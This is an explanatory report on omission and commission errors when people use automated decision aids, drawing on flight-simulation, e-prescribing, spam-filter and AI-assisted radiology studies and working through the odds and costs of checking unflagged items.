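# Omission errors with automated decision aids: how the absence of an alert changes what people check

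## What an omission error is and how it differs from a commission error

In research on how people work with automation, an omission error is a failure to notice or act on a problem because an automated aid gave no alert about it. A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong alert or recommendation even though better information was available. Psychologists developed both terms in the 1990s, largely to describe errors in cockpits, and researchers have since applied them to hospital prescribing, cancer screening and hiring.

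A *decision aid* is any system that processes a stream of items or events and draws a person's attention to a few of them, but leaves the decision to that person. Examples are spam filters, spell-checkers, collision warnings and the software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. An *alert* or *flag* is any mark, warning or prompt the aid uses to single out an item. All other items are *unflagged*. The aid may have scored an unflagged item as harmless, or it may never have processed the item because the file type was unreadable or a sensor had failed. These two cases usually look the same on the screen.

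### The four outcomes

Take a filter that puts a warning on malicious email. Its *targets*, the things it is there to find, are the malicious messages. The filter has two outputs, a warning or nothing, and each message is either malicious or genuine, so there are four possible outcomes. With invented figures for 1,000 messages:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious (20) | 16 hits | 4 misses |
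| Genuine (980) | 49 false alarms | 931 correct silences |

The *hit rate* is the share of targets that the aid flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The *base rate* is the share of targets among all items before the aid has sorted them, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The hit rate and false-alarm rate describe the filter at a given setting, while the base rate describes the mail. A bank under sustained attack and a village library could have very different base rates with the same filter and setting.

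Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, point out that a more sensitive tool tends to produce more false prompts as well as more hits, and that each false prompt takes up the user's time and attention. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use and misuse automation, attributed much of the neglect of automated aids to false alarms. They added that designers often set the trade-off between hits and false alarms without considering the base rate. When targets are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits (49 against 16 in the table).

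### Omission and commission

Omission and commission errors both occur when the aid fails and the person goes along with it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on a research programme she ran with Kathleen Mosier, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. She defines a commission error as following an automated directive or warning without verifying it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Alberdi and colleagues, restating the definitions of Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, make explicit that an omission error also requires other indications of the problem, which the person failed to act on.

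Suppose an accounts clerk receives a malicious message with new bank details for a supplier, and the filter doesn't flag it. She would normally spot that the sender's address is one letter off, but with no warning on the message, she makes an omission error and opens the attachment. The next day the filter marks a genuine invoice as spam. She makes a commission error by deleting it because of the mark, even though she has dealt with the sender for years and the order number matches her records.

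The definitions depend on the clerk having better information in each case than the filter gave her. If the malicious message had come from the supplier's own hijacked account and had nothing noticeably odd in it, opening it would have done just as much damage. But it would be hard to say that the missing warning had misled her, since she would have opened the message with or without a filter.

Some wrong decisions fit neither definition. If the clerk sees a warning on a malicious message and opens it anyway, she has missed a target even though the aid warned her correctly. Researchers sometimes count such errors as omission errors. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 medical students a simulated prescribing system and scored every prescribing error that a student failed to detect as an "omission error". Their count includes errors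 that students made by overriding a correct alert and errors in scenarios with no aid. A single measure across all conditions is useful in an experiment, but this one counts all misses, only some of which are omission errors in the causal sense.

### Reliance and compliance

Both errors come from habits that are usually useful. Meyer gave these habits their common names in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). *Compliance* means acting because the aid gives an alert, and *reliance* means taking no action because it gives none. The results of an earlier study, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested that compliance and reliance might be two dimensions of people's trust in a warning system.

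"Action" in Meyer's sense means the protective response, such as reporting a message or grounding an aircraft, so a clerk who opens an unflagged message in the ordinary way has taken no action. Alberdi and colleagues stress that inaction counts as reliance only if the absence of a warning caused it. Someone who never reports suspicious mail, with or without a filter, is not relying on the filter.

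Alberdi and colleagues attribute omission errors to undue reliance, where a person fails to act on a target because no warning came, and commission errors to undue compliance, where a person acts on an incorrect warning.

Either habit is "undue" first of all because the aid was wrong. When the aid is right, compliance prevents many errors. In the prescribing experiment of Lyell and colleagues, students missed 49.1% of the planted errors without an aid and 8.3% when the aid correctly flagged them. Reliance mostly saves time. In the invented table, 935 messages carry no warning, and a clerk who examined each of them as closely as she would without a filter would save little time by having one. Alberdi and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that operators may know full well that an aid is imperfect and still depend on it, especially under a heavy workload, to keep their attention free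 for other tasks. The clerk who opened the malicious attachment was doing what had worked for nearly every other unflagged message.

Because the habits are separate, it is too coarse to ask whether people trust an aid too much. If an aid raises many false alarms but rarely misses a target, its users have good reason to doubt its alerts and very little reason to doubt its silence. Users of an aid that flags only the most blatant cases have good reason to trust its alerts but not its silence. Much of the literature blurs this distinction by using "reliance" for any dependence on automation. Parasuraman and Riley's "overreliance", for instance, covers both habits. This report uses "reliance" in Meyer's narrow sense.

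### Automation bias and complacency

Researchers attribute these errors to automation bias or complacency, and often use the two terms interchangeably. *Automation bias* means using an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant.

The term "automation bias" goes back to Mosier and Skitka, who in 1996 described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Alberdi and colleagues trace the term to work by Mosier and others in which pilots made both omission and commission errors in a simulated flight. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 paper on automated advice in hiring, still quotes the definition, in a form that names the two errors as the results of the bias.

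In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation in general, and said that it could result in failures of monitoring or in decision biases. Complacency would fall mainly under the former, and automation bias under the latter. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention playing a central role in both. Researchers have still not settled how the two are related. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) report that some researchers stress their different causes and others their shared mechanisms. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably for simplicity.

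It makes sense to distinguish complacency from error because each can occur without the other. A security officer who almost never audits the mail filter may be complacent for years without making an error, if the filter does not fail. Conversely, Lyell and colleagues mention earlier studies in which some people made commission errors after looking at all the information they needed, which researchers have called "looking but not seeing". Too little checking cannot explain those errors, which arose from what people did with the information once they had it.

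A person can also examine an unflagged item carefully and still judge it differently than they would without the aid. The clerk might report any message with one odd feature when she has no filter, but want to see two or three when a filter has raised no warning. The filter has raised her *response threshold*, which is how strong the evidence must look before she treats an item as a target. Alberdi and colleagues list this as one of three main ways a decision aid could make people miss more targets. The other two are that people stop searching too soon and that they give the aid's prompts more weight than its designers intended.

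The term "complacency" also blames the user. Alberdi and colleagues object that it conveys a value judgement and that researchers do not agree on what it is or how to measure it. They cite Neville Moray's argument that the fault often lies in the tool. In their own study of computer-aided breast screening, they found effects of automation bias that they could not attribute to complacency and that could occur even when readers said they mistrusted the software. That seems a strong reason not to make complacency the default explanation for a missed target. The definition used here at least requires evidence of how often the user checked and how often the aid's record and the stakes called for a check, neither of which can be inferred from a missed target alone.

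### When a miss counts as an omission error

An investigator can usually establish that a person missed a target and that the aid had not flagged it. The definition also requires that the person missed it *because* the aid had not flagged it, and no single case can show this. People miss malicious emails, tumours and prescribing errors without any aid. Showing that the absence of an alert did harm requires evidence that comparable people without the aid would have caught the same targets more often. Alberdi and colleagues build this comparison into their account, which tries to explain why a person's miss rate might be higher with computer support than without it. Skitka's simulated flight task likewise gave people with and without an aid the same unannounced events.

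In the prescribing experiment, students missed 77.8% of prescribing errors when the aid failed to flag them, compared with 49.1% when they had no aid. The difference of 28.7 percentage points is only a little over a third of the misses with the aid, and even that may not be due to the missing alert alone. In the scenarios where the aid failed to flag the real error, it also raised a false alert about a safe medicine, and dealing with that alert could have drawn students away from the rest of the list.

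A difference like this is also a net figure. Alberdi and colleagues found that the screening software reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased some readers' errors on others. If a faulty aid made a few students more careful, it must have harmed more of them than the 28.7-point difference suggests, because the gains would have cancelled some of the losses. The group comparison therefore sets a lower limit on the harm, and it doesn't show which students were harmed.

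The comparison also needs to use the same targets. Many of the malicious messages that get past a filter will be carefully made and would fool a good number of readers even without a filter. Comparing how often people fall for these messages with how often they fall for malicious mail in general would therefore exaggerate the effect of the missing warning.

A raw count overstates the number of errors an aid causes much less for commission errors than for omission errors. Skitka held that commission errors, as she defines them, are logically possible only with an aid, so a comparison without one makes no sense. Researchers can still measure how often people take the same wrong action unprompted, however. Lyell and colleagues found that students failed to prescribe a safe medicine in 7.4% of scenarios without an aid, and in 64.3% when a false alert warned them against it. Few people withhold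 a safe medicine for no reason, so a raw count of commission errors comes fairly close to the number that the aid caused. In the same experiment, the miss rate on unflagged items without any aid was already nearly two-thirds of the rate with a silent one, so a raw count of those misses includes many that the aid did not cause.

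## Experiments that compare the same missed events with and without an aid

In the first of the five studies in her NASA report, Skitka gave 80 undergraduates a simulated flight task and compared those with and without an aid on the same targets.

Each student flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes. The most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle, and the student also had to watch a map and a set of gauges at the same time. When the aircraft passed a waypoint on the map, the student had to press one of two buttons, depending on the waypoint's colour. When a gauge went into its red zone, the student had to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if three gauges went red together. The gauges returned to normal by themselves after ten seconds, so a student who looked away for too long lost the chance to respond.

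The eight flights included 100 of these events. Half the students had only the map and the gauges. The other half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events, two of each kind, and on six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Skitka told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information but that all their other instruments were always accurate, so they knew they could catch all six unannounced events by looking at the screen.

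Skitka counted an event as missed only if a student did nothing. Pressing the wrong button did not count as a miss, because it showed that the student had noticed something. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events (41%), and students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The degrees of freedom reported for this comparison would normally correspond to 64 students rather than 80, and she does not explain why, but the gap between the two groups is very large.

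In her discussion, Skitka puts the aided students' accuracy on the six events at 65%, but their mean of 2.44 misses implies 59%. The 65% is probably a mix-up with the error rate for the wrong instructions, because students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, or 65%. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the study in a journal in 1999. An Aviation Today article about that version gives error rates of about 65% for false prompts, 41% for silent events and 3% for the same events without an aid.

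### What the aid gained and lost overall

A breakdown of the 100 events shows that the report's totals also support the 59% figure. The figures for silent events and wrong instructions follow from Skitka's means by subtraction.

| Average number handled correctly | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events on which the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
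| 6 events with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.08 | 6.01 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The figures in the aided column add up exactly if students missed an average of 2.44 events that the aid did not flag. The 6.01 in the unaided column is a full score of 6 with a rounding error. Students without an aid could not follow wrong instructions because they received none.

Over all 100 events in the NASA report, students with the aid gave about five more correct responses than students without it, despite the aid's failures. The abstract of the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), gives the opposite impression. It says that unaided participants out-performed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid, which is true of the twelve events on which the aid failed.

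Which group gives more correct responses overall depends on how often the aid fails. The aid added about 0.13 correct responses per event on the 88 events with correct prompts and reduced them by about 0.38 per event on the six silent events, so one silent failure undid the benefit of about three correct prompts. This calculation treats all events as equally important, which may be reasonable for button presses in a laboratory, but in a real cockpit one missed engine warning could easily matter more than a dozen late position reports.

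The 3% miss rate makes the unaided students look more alert than they were. They responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 ordinary events, and there is no obvious reason they would have been so much more alert during the six test events. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring, since any response counted on a test event but only the correct one counted on an ordinary event. Both groups were scored the same way on the six test events, so the comparison between them is still valid.

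The aided students failed to notice two in five of the events the aid missed, even though on average they underrated the aid. They estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. People may well rely on an aid to keep their attention free for other tasks, but these students showed no sign of that benefit. Their joystick tracking was no better than that of the unaided students, and they rated the experiment as equally difficult.

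Individual students' opinions of the aid did correlate with their errors. Skitka's table of correlations shows that students who thought the aid more reliable made more errors, although she writes that those who thought it most reliable made the fewest. Students made fewer omission errors if they thought the aid had missed more events (a correlation of −0.32, not statistically significant with 39 students) or had given more wrong instructions (−0.35, significant). They missed more silent events if they believed that the aid made them more accurate or that it let them offload responsibility for the map and gauges (0.44 in both cases).

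Skitka collected these opinions after the flights, so they don't establish that doubting an aid makes people check. A student who had caught most of the events the aid missed had also seen it fail more often, and could just as easily have come to doubt it as a result.

### Targets that people often miss anyway

In Skitka's task, anyone who looked at the right gauge could see the problem. Many real-world targets take knowledge and some searching to find, and people miss a good share of them even without an aid.

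In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students worked through nine scenarios. In each, the student read a short patient history and entered a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was unsafe for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. To find the error, the student had to connect a medicine with an allergy, a test result, a medical condition or another medicine on the list. Students could use a standard drug reference on the prescribing screens. The researchers warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always double-check.

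Each student worked through three scenarios without the alert system, three in which it flagged the unsafe medicine and three in which it failed to. Students missed 49.1% of the errors without the system, 8.3% when it flagged them and 77.8% when it failed to. The researchers randomly allocated the scenarios to the conditions for each student, so harder errors can't explain why students missed the most when the system failed to flag them.

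The increase was similar for short and long lists. With three medicines, students missed 45.8% of errors when they worked without alerts and 79.2% when the system failed to alert them. With eight medicines, the figures were 48.3% and 75.0%. Lyell and colleagues had expected longer lists and interruptions to make students rely on the system more, but found no effect of either. They suspect that the long lists were not hard enough to make a difference, since students working without alerts missed about half of the errors on short lists too.

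The silent aid accounts for a much smaller share of the misses in the prescribing experiment than in the flight task. Misses above the unaided rate made up a little over a third of the aided students' misses in prescribing, compared with more than nine in ten in Skitka's flight task. The increases in the miss rate were closer, at 29 and 38 percentage points. A plausible reason for the difference in shares is that students could catch a gauge in the red just by looking, so those who stopped looking missed events they would almost always have caught, whereas students who stopped checking prescriptions would have missed about half the errors even if they had checked.

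In the prescribing experiment, every scenario with a missing alert also had a false one. This confound may have led students to stop looking for errors, as well as taking up their time. When the alerts worked, each scenario produced one alert, for the one real error. A student used to this pattern could remove the flagged medicine and reasonably feel that the job was done. Radiologists call a similar effect "satisfaction of search", in which finding one abnormality makes a reader less likely to find the next.

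The false alert could also have helped some students. Anyone who looked up the safe medicine and found nothing wrong with it knew the system had made a mistake and had good reason to check the rest of the list. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because it had no scenario in which the system was on but raised no alerts. The 77.8% miss rate is therefore for an unflagged error on a list where the system has wrongly flagged something else, which is fairly common in hospitals, and not for a list with no alerts.

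Spell-checkers do not mark wrong words that are spelled correctly. In *Does spell-checking software need a warning label?* (2005), Dennis Galletta and colleagues had people proofread a business letter with a word processor's spelling and grammar checker on or off. With the checker on, people missed more of the errors it left unmarked, and those with strong verbal skills lost much of their advantage over the others. This would make sense if people read less carefully with the checker on, because good proofreaders would otherwise have found more of those errors themselves.

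### Pilots and mammogram readers

Studies of professionals do not show that they are immune to omission errors, even though professionals, unlike students, have experience of the work and something at stake. However, few of these studies have as clean a comparison as Skitka's.

In a 1998 study of automation bias, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which automated systems failed in ways that invited omission and commission errors. These were pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens and automate much of the flying. The researchers varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this made no significant difference. In a later analysis of the same data, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who *felt* accountable, whatever condition they were in, double-checked the automation more often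 and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them check more, or conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

The study shows that trained pilots can make both kinds of error. It compared levels of accountability, so it does not show how many of the same events the pilots would have missed without the automation. Aviation Today describes Skitka's later experiment with students as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid.

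When the pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Their reports of what they intended to do were not much more reliable. Aviation Today describes simulator trials in which a computer display falsely indicated an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, though they later wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Although this was a commission error, it is relevant to omission errors because an investigator who asks someone after a miss whether they checked the other indicators may get a sincere but inaccurate answer.

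In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi and colleagues compared breast screening professionals with and without detection software. Twenty trained readers received 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, along with the software's marks. Another 19 readers judged the same mammograms without the software. The researchers had chosen many cancers for which the software's output was wrong. The readers with the software found fewer of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly.

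Lyell and colleagues count this study among the few that had found omission errors in healthcare before their own. The study is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because the researchers added the unaided group afterwards, to explain a surprising result. If the 19 new readers happened to be better at the job, that would account for some of the difference. However, the loss was concentrated where the software failed, which a general difference in skill would not obviously produce.

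A more recent eye-tracking study removes that worry by having the same people read with and without the aid. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the study's ten professional British breast-screening readers had a lower median sensitivity to cancers the AI had missed when they used the AI (39%) than when they read unaided (71%). Sensitivity is the share of cancers a reader finds. The study was small and its test set contained many AI errors, and Sánchez treats the result only as a signal that needs following up.

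### AI misses and AI false alarms in recent reader studies

Many studies of "automation bias" in medical imaging are about what happens when software marks something that isn't there. But a reader could be good at dismissing false marks and still be poor at finding unmarked disease.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested only false alarms. Nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels twice, at least four weeks apart, once with AI marks and once without. Half the scans had at least one false mark. The least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 63.3% of the places the AI had falsely marked when they read without the AI, but in only 23.3% when they read with it. The most experienced readers were just as certain with the marks as without them.

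Kim and colleagues did not assess whether the AI's misses affect experienced radiologists, but they think it conceivable that such misses would lead readers to miss more aneurysms. Their findings give some grounds for concern. Average reading time fell by about a quarter with the AI, from 179 to 136 seconds, and it fell in every experience group. Many readers assumed that the company had tuned its software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might have missed. Published hit rates for this type of software range from 67% to 100%, so that assumption would be quite unsafe for some products.

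Of the six reader studies from 2025 and 2026 considered here, only this one tests false alarms alone. The other five include AI misses in some form, but they differ a lot in how much they show about omission errors.

Two of these experiments count misses and false alarms separately. In one, *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm. This would mean that readers accept a missing alert almost as often as a false one. The figures are slightly uncertain, because the paper also reports that readers did not follow 30% of the false alarms, which brings the total for false alarms to 106%.

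More importantly, "followed the AI" means only that the reader's answer agreed with the AI's. Some readers, probably quite a few, would have missed the same abnormalities on their own, since their unaided performance was modest. Their area under the curve was 68.9% without the AI and 90.0% with it, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Estimating omission errors from the 70% would require subtracting the share of these same abnormalities that readers missed without help.

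*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), a study of children with osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease), seems to point the other way. At least five radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. In 24 of those 76, the AI had raised a false alarm. In the other 52 it had missed a fracture, so the missing mark did not stop these radiologists from finding it.

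But the 52 cases include only disagreements with the AI. They leave out any case where most of the radiologists accepted an AI miss, so the count doesn't measure how often the absence of an alert misled them. The radiologists had also read the images in an earlier round without the AI. Comparing the two rounds for the fractures that the AI missed would measure that effect directly.

In both studies, readers agreed with one another more when they had the AI. Agreement rose from 26% to 72% in the ultrasound study, and from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination on the scale used in the fracture study. Much of this increase is presumably because more readers were right. It could also mean that they were missing the same things, which would matter wherever a hospital relies on a second reader to catch what the first missed.

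*Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (2026) gives an example of how completely readers can depend on an AI's marks. In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a tiny camera, and a reader searches the images of the bowel for lesions. Readers who had AI assistance recorded only lesions that the AI had already boxed.

Even so, the readers did far better with the AI than without it. Out of 1,550 lesions, they missed 18 with the AI and 211 in conventional reading. Even if dependence on the AI caused all 18 misses, that harm would be small compared with the benefit of finding 193 more lesions. The readers may also have had very little left to find. When an aid flags nearly everything, a reader who searches carefully and one who only looks at the boxes will produce almost the same list, and their results will differ noticeably only if the aid gets worse.

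The main figures in the remaining two studies combine AI misses with AI false alarms. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people interpreted X-rays, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). This design probably underestimates omission errors, because everyone had already examined the image before the feedback appeared, so the AI could not lead them to skip the search. People using a spam filter or a prescribing system often see the aid's output first.

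*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compares first opinions from an AI with those from a human colleague, not with having no aid. When the first opinion was wrong, a second reader was more likely to overturn it if it came from the AI, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen threshold it raised more false alarms than a human reader. The result is a reminder that people also defer to other people. The study can't show whether the second reader would have found more cancers without a first opinion.

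In a well-known experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested diagnostic category that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct answers fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. These readers always received a suggestion, and a wrong category that makes a cancer look harmless is explicit bad advice. There is no reason to assume that readers are affected in the same way when an AI misses a cancer and leaves the image unmarked.

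### Error rates set by the experimenter

In all the controlled experiments, the researchers decided how often the aid would fail. Skitka's aid missed 6% of events. The prescribing system of Lyell and colleagues missed half of the errors whenever it was switched on, and half of its alerts were false. Researchers need to observe enough failures, and at a realistic rate that might take thousands of cases. But because the researchers chose the failure rates, the overall results of these experiments, unlike the miss rates on silent events, are of little use in judging whether an aid is worth having.

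One can combine the separate miss rates to see what would happen with a different aid. If *h* is the aid's hit rate, people will miss

*h* × (miss rate on flagged targets) + (1 − *h*) × (miss rate on unflagged targets)

of all targets. With the figures from the prescribing experiment, a hit rate of 50% gives 0.5 × 8.3% + 0.5 × 77.8%, or about 43%. That is slightly better than the 49.1% that students missed with no alerts, even though the system failed half the time. The break-even point is a hit rate of about 41%. With a hit rate of 90%, students would miss about 15% of errors, and half of those misses would come from the one error in ten that the system had not flagged.

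Some aids in real use fall below that break-even point. Sánchez describes a commercial sepsis model, used in hundreds of American hospitals, that had a hit rate of 33% when outside researchers tested it. If doctors responded to it as the students responded to prescribing alerts, they would miss about 55% of cases, more than the students missed without help. This is only an illustration, since sepsis and prescribing errors are very different targets, and it leaves out the harm from false alerts.

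The formula assumes that people would miss unflagged targets at the same rate whatever the aid's hit rate, which is unlikely. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which highly accurate automation increased automation bias, making people less able to notice the remaining failures. The 77.8% could therefore be too low for a system that is nearly always right. It could also be too high, because it includes the effect of the false alerts, and a better system would presumably raise fewer of them. In the experiment, chance decided which errors went unflagged, whereas a real aid tends to miss the difficult ones, which people would miss more often anyway.

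The artificial setting could push the results in either direction. Nobody in these experiments could harm a patient or crash an aircraft, which might make people careless. But researchers explicitly told the students that the aid could be wrong, and readers in a study know that they are there to look for disease, which might make them more careful. Kim and colleagues thought that their radiologists had probably read the scans more thoroughly than usual. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had an average age of 24, and only 5.8% of them had any training in electronic prescribing. Experienced doctors would probably miss fewer errors without an aid. It is unclear whether their performance would drop less when the aid failed, since the performance of Galletta's best proofreaders dropped a great deal.

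Trials in ordinary practice avoid these problems but rarely isolate the effect of a missing alert. The largest that Sánchez reviews, MASAI, randomised more than 105,000 women in Sweden to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. The rate of cancers found between screening rounds, some of which will have been missed at screening, was no worse with the AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). This is good evidence that the AI did not increase missed cancers overall. It does not show whether radiologists overlooked some cancers *because* the AI had not marked them, since the extra cancers found with AI support could easily outnumber a few such misses.

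## What the absence of an alert is worth as evidence

If an aid is at all accurate, the absence of an alert is evidence that an item is harmless. People who check unflagged items less closely may therefore be reasoning well, even if they sometimes miss a target they would have caught without the aid. The aid's hit rate and false-alarm rate determine how much the absence of an alert should lower their estimate of the risk, and the remaining risk also depends on the base rate of targets.

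### How silence changes the odds

Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages, of which 1% are malicious. Its filter has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. (These figures, like all the mail figures below, are invented.) The filter flags 95 of the 100 malicious messages and misses five. It also flags about 50 of the 9,900 genuine messages, leaving about 9,850 unflagged. So about 1 in 1,970 unflagged messages is malicious, compared with 1 in 100 messages before filtering.

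The general rule is easiest to state in odds, meaning the chance that an item is a target divided by the chance that it isn't. A chance of 1 in 100 is the same as odds of 1 to 99. If *p* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, unflagged targets make up *p*(1 − *h*) of all items and unflagged harmless items make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Dividing one by the other gives:

odds of a target after silence = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*)

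Here *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds that an item is a target before the aid has sorted anything. The other fraction is the probability of no alert for a target divided by the probability of no alert for a harmless item. In the example it is 0.05/0.995, or about 0.05, so the absence of a warning cuts the odds to about a twentieth. If the filter never examined a message, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

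The false-alarm rate makes very little difference to this result. If it were ten times as high, at 5%, the chance that an unflagged message was malicious would rise only from 1 in 1,970 to about 1 in 1,880. The chance that a flagged message was malicious would fall from about 66% to 16%, because the filter would raise 495 false alarms alongside its 95 hits.

The base rate matters much more. If 10% of the mail were malicious, about 1 in 180 unflagged messages would be too. This affects how to interpret the experiments. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) notes that fewer than 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it, but that trials use a much higher proportion of cancers to stay reasonably short. In the 2004 mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues, half the cases were cancers. At that base rate, if the absence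 of an alert were as informative as it is with the mail filter, the chance of cancer in an unflagged case would still be about 1 in 21. A mammogram reader who brought the habits of ordinary screening to such a test would trust the absence of an alert far too much, although the same habits might be reasonable at work.

The hit rate is also an average over different kinds of target. Suppose the filter catches only 20% of a new kind of attack. For these messages the fraction is 0.80/0.995, so silence cuts the odds by only about a fifth. This is easy to miss in the overall hit rate. If five of the 100 malicious messages were of the new kind, the filter could catch one of them and 94 of the other 95, for a hit rate of 95%. Four of the five messages it missed would then be of the new kind.

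### When a check is worth its cost

A small chance of harm can still justify a check if the harm is large or the check is quick. Checking an item pays when:

chance that it is a target × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a clerk who checks a malicious message has a 50% chance of recognising it, and that recognising it avoids a loss of $2,000. Checking an unflagged message in the example is then worth 1/1,970 × 0.5 × $2,000, or about $0.51, which covers about 46 seconds of her time at $40 an hour. Without the filter, the same check would be worth $10, or 15 minutes. If the filter's hit rate rises to 99%, the value of a check falls to about $0.10, or nine seconds.

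So it can be sensible to check less as an aid improves, even if more targets get through. Suppose a check costs 40 cents. With a hit rate of 95%, it pays to check every unflagged message, and the checks catch half of the five malicious ones, so 2.5 get through on average. With a hit rate of 97%, a check is worth only about 30 cents, so the clerk stops checking and all three malicious messages that the filter missed get through. The clerk now misses all of the unflagged targets instead of half, but the company saves nearly $4,000 in checking and loses only an extra $1,000 to attacks.

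That calculation treats all unflagged messages alike, but some kinds are riskier than others. Suppose 1 in 50 requests to change a supplier's bank details is malicious, and the filter catches only 20% of the malicious ones. An unflagged request then has about a 1 in 62 chance of being malicious, and checking it is worth about $16, more than 30 times as much as checking the average unflagged message. The clerk should check these requests carefully, even if it makes sense to accept most other unflagged mail without checking.

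The answer also depends on whose time and losses one counts. The clerk spends her own time checking, while her employer bears most of the loss if she doesn't. In cancer screening, the patient suffers most from a missed cancer. People who mainly consider the effects on themselves may check less than others would want, even if they know the odds exactly.

### Misses that people and machines share

The chance that a check finds the target is the share a person would find *among the targets the aid missed*. This chance is also easy to overestimate by using the share they would find among all targets.

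Suppose the filter misses 5% of malicious messages and the clerk, working separately, misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 20% of that 5%, or 1% of all malicious messages. But the messages that fool the filter may be unusually well made. If the clerk misses 60% of those, 3% of malicious messages get through. Her check of an unflagged message is then worth about 41 cents instead of 81, because she catches 40% of the malicious messages the filter missed, not her usual 80%.

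Strigini and his co-authors express this by adding a term to the usual product:

chance that both miss = machine's miss rate × person's miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how far the same cases are difficult for both the machine and the person. In the mail example it is 2 percentage points, the difference between 1% and 3%. It can be negative if the machine is particularly good at the cases people find hard. An aid like that can be more useful than one with a better hit rate. If a second filter missed 10% of malicious messages but the clerk caught nine in ten of those, 1% would get through, compared with 3% for the filter that missed 5%.

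Some of the misses the clerk shares with the filter may be omission errors, made because she has stopped looking closely at unflagged mail. But the covariance formula assumes that the person searches as they would without the machine. Strigini and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on this assumption in breast screening, even when the official procedure told readers to examine the films without the machine first.

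They therefore turned to a second model, which uses one miss rate for targets the machine flags and another for targets it doesn't, and calculates the result for each class of case. They illustrated it with two classes of cancer, using figures that do not come from any real product but whose orders of magnitude they consider realistic.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers in ordinary use | 90% | 10% |
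| Missed by the software | 7% | 41% |
| Missed by the reader when the software marks them | 14% | 40% |
| Missed by the reader when the software does not | 18% | 90% |
| Missed by the reader overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

The reader in this example misses 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on difficult cancers to a tenth would lower that rate to 17.1%. The same improvement on easy cancers would lower it only to 18.7%, even though they are nine-tenths of the total, because the reader finds most of them whether or not the software marks them. Software that missed nothing would still leave a miss rate of 16.6%, since the reader also dismisses some of the cancers that the software marks.

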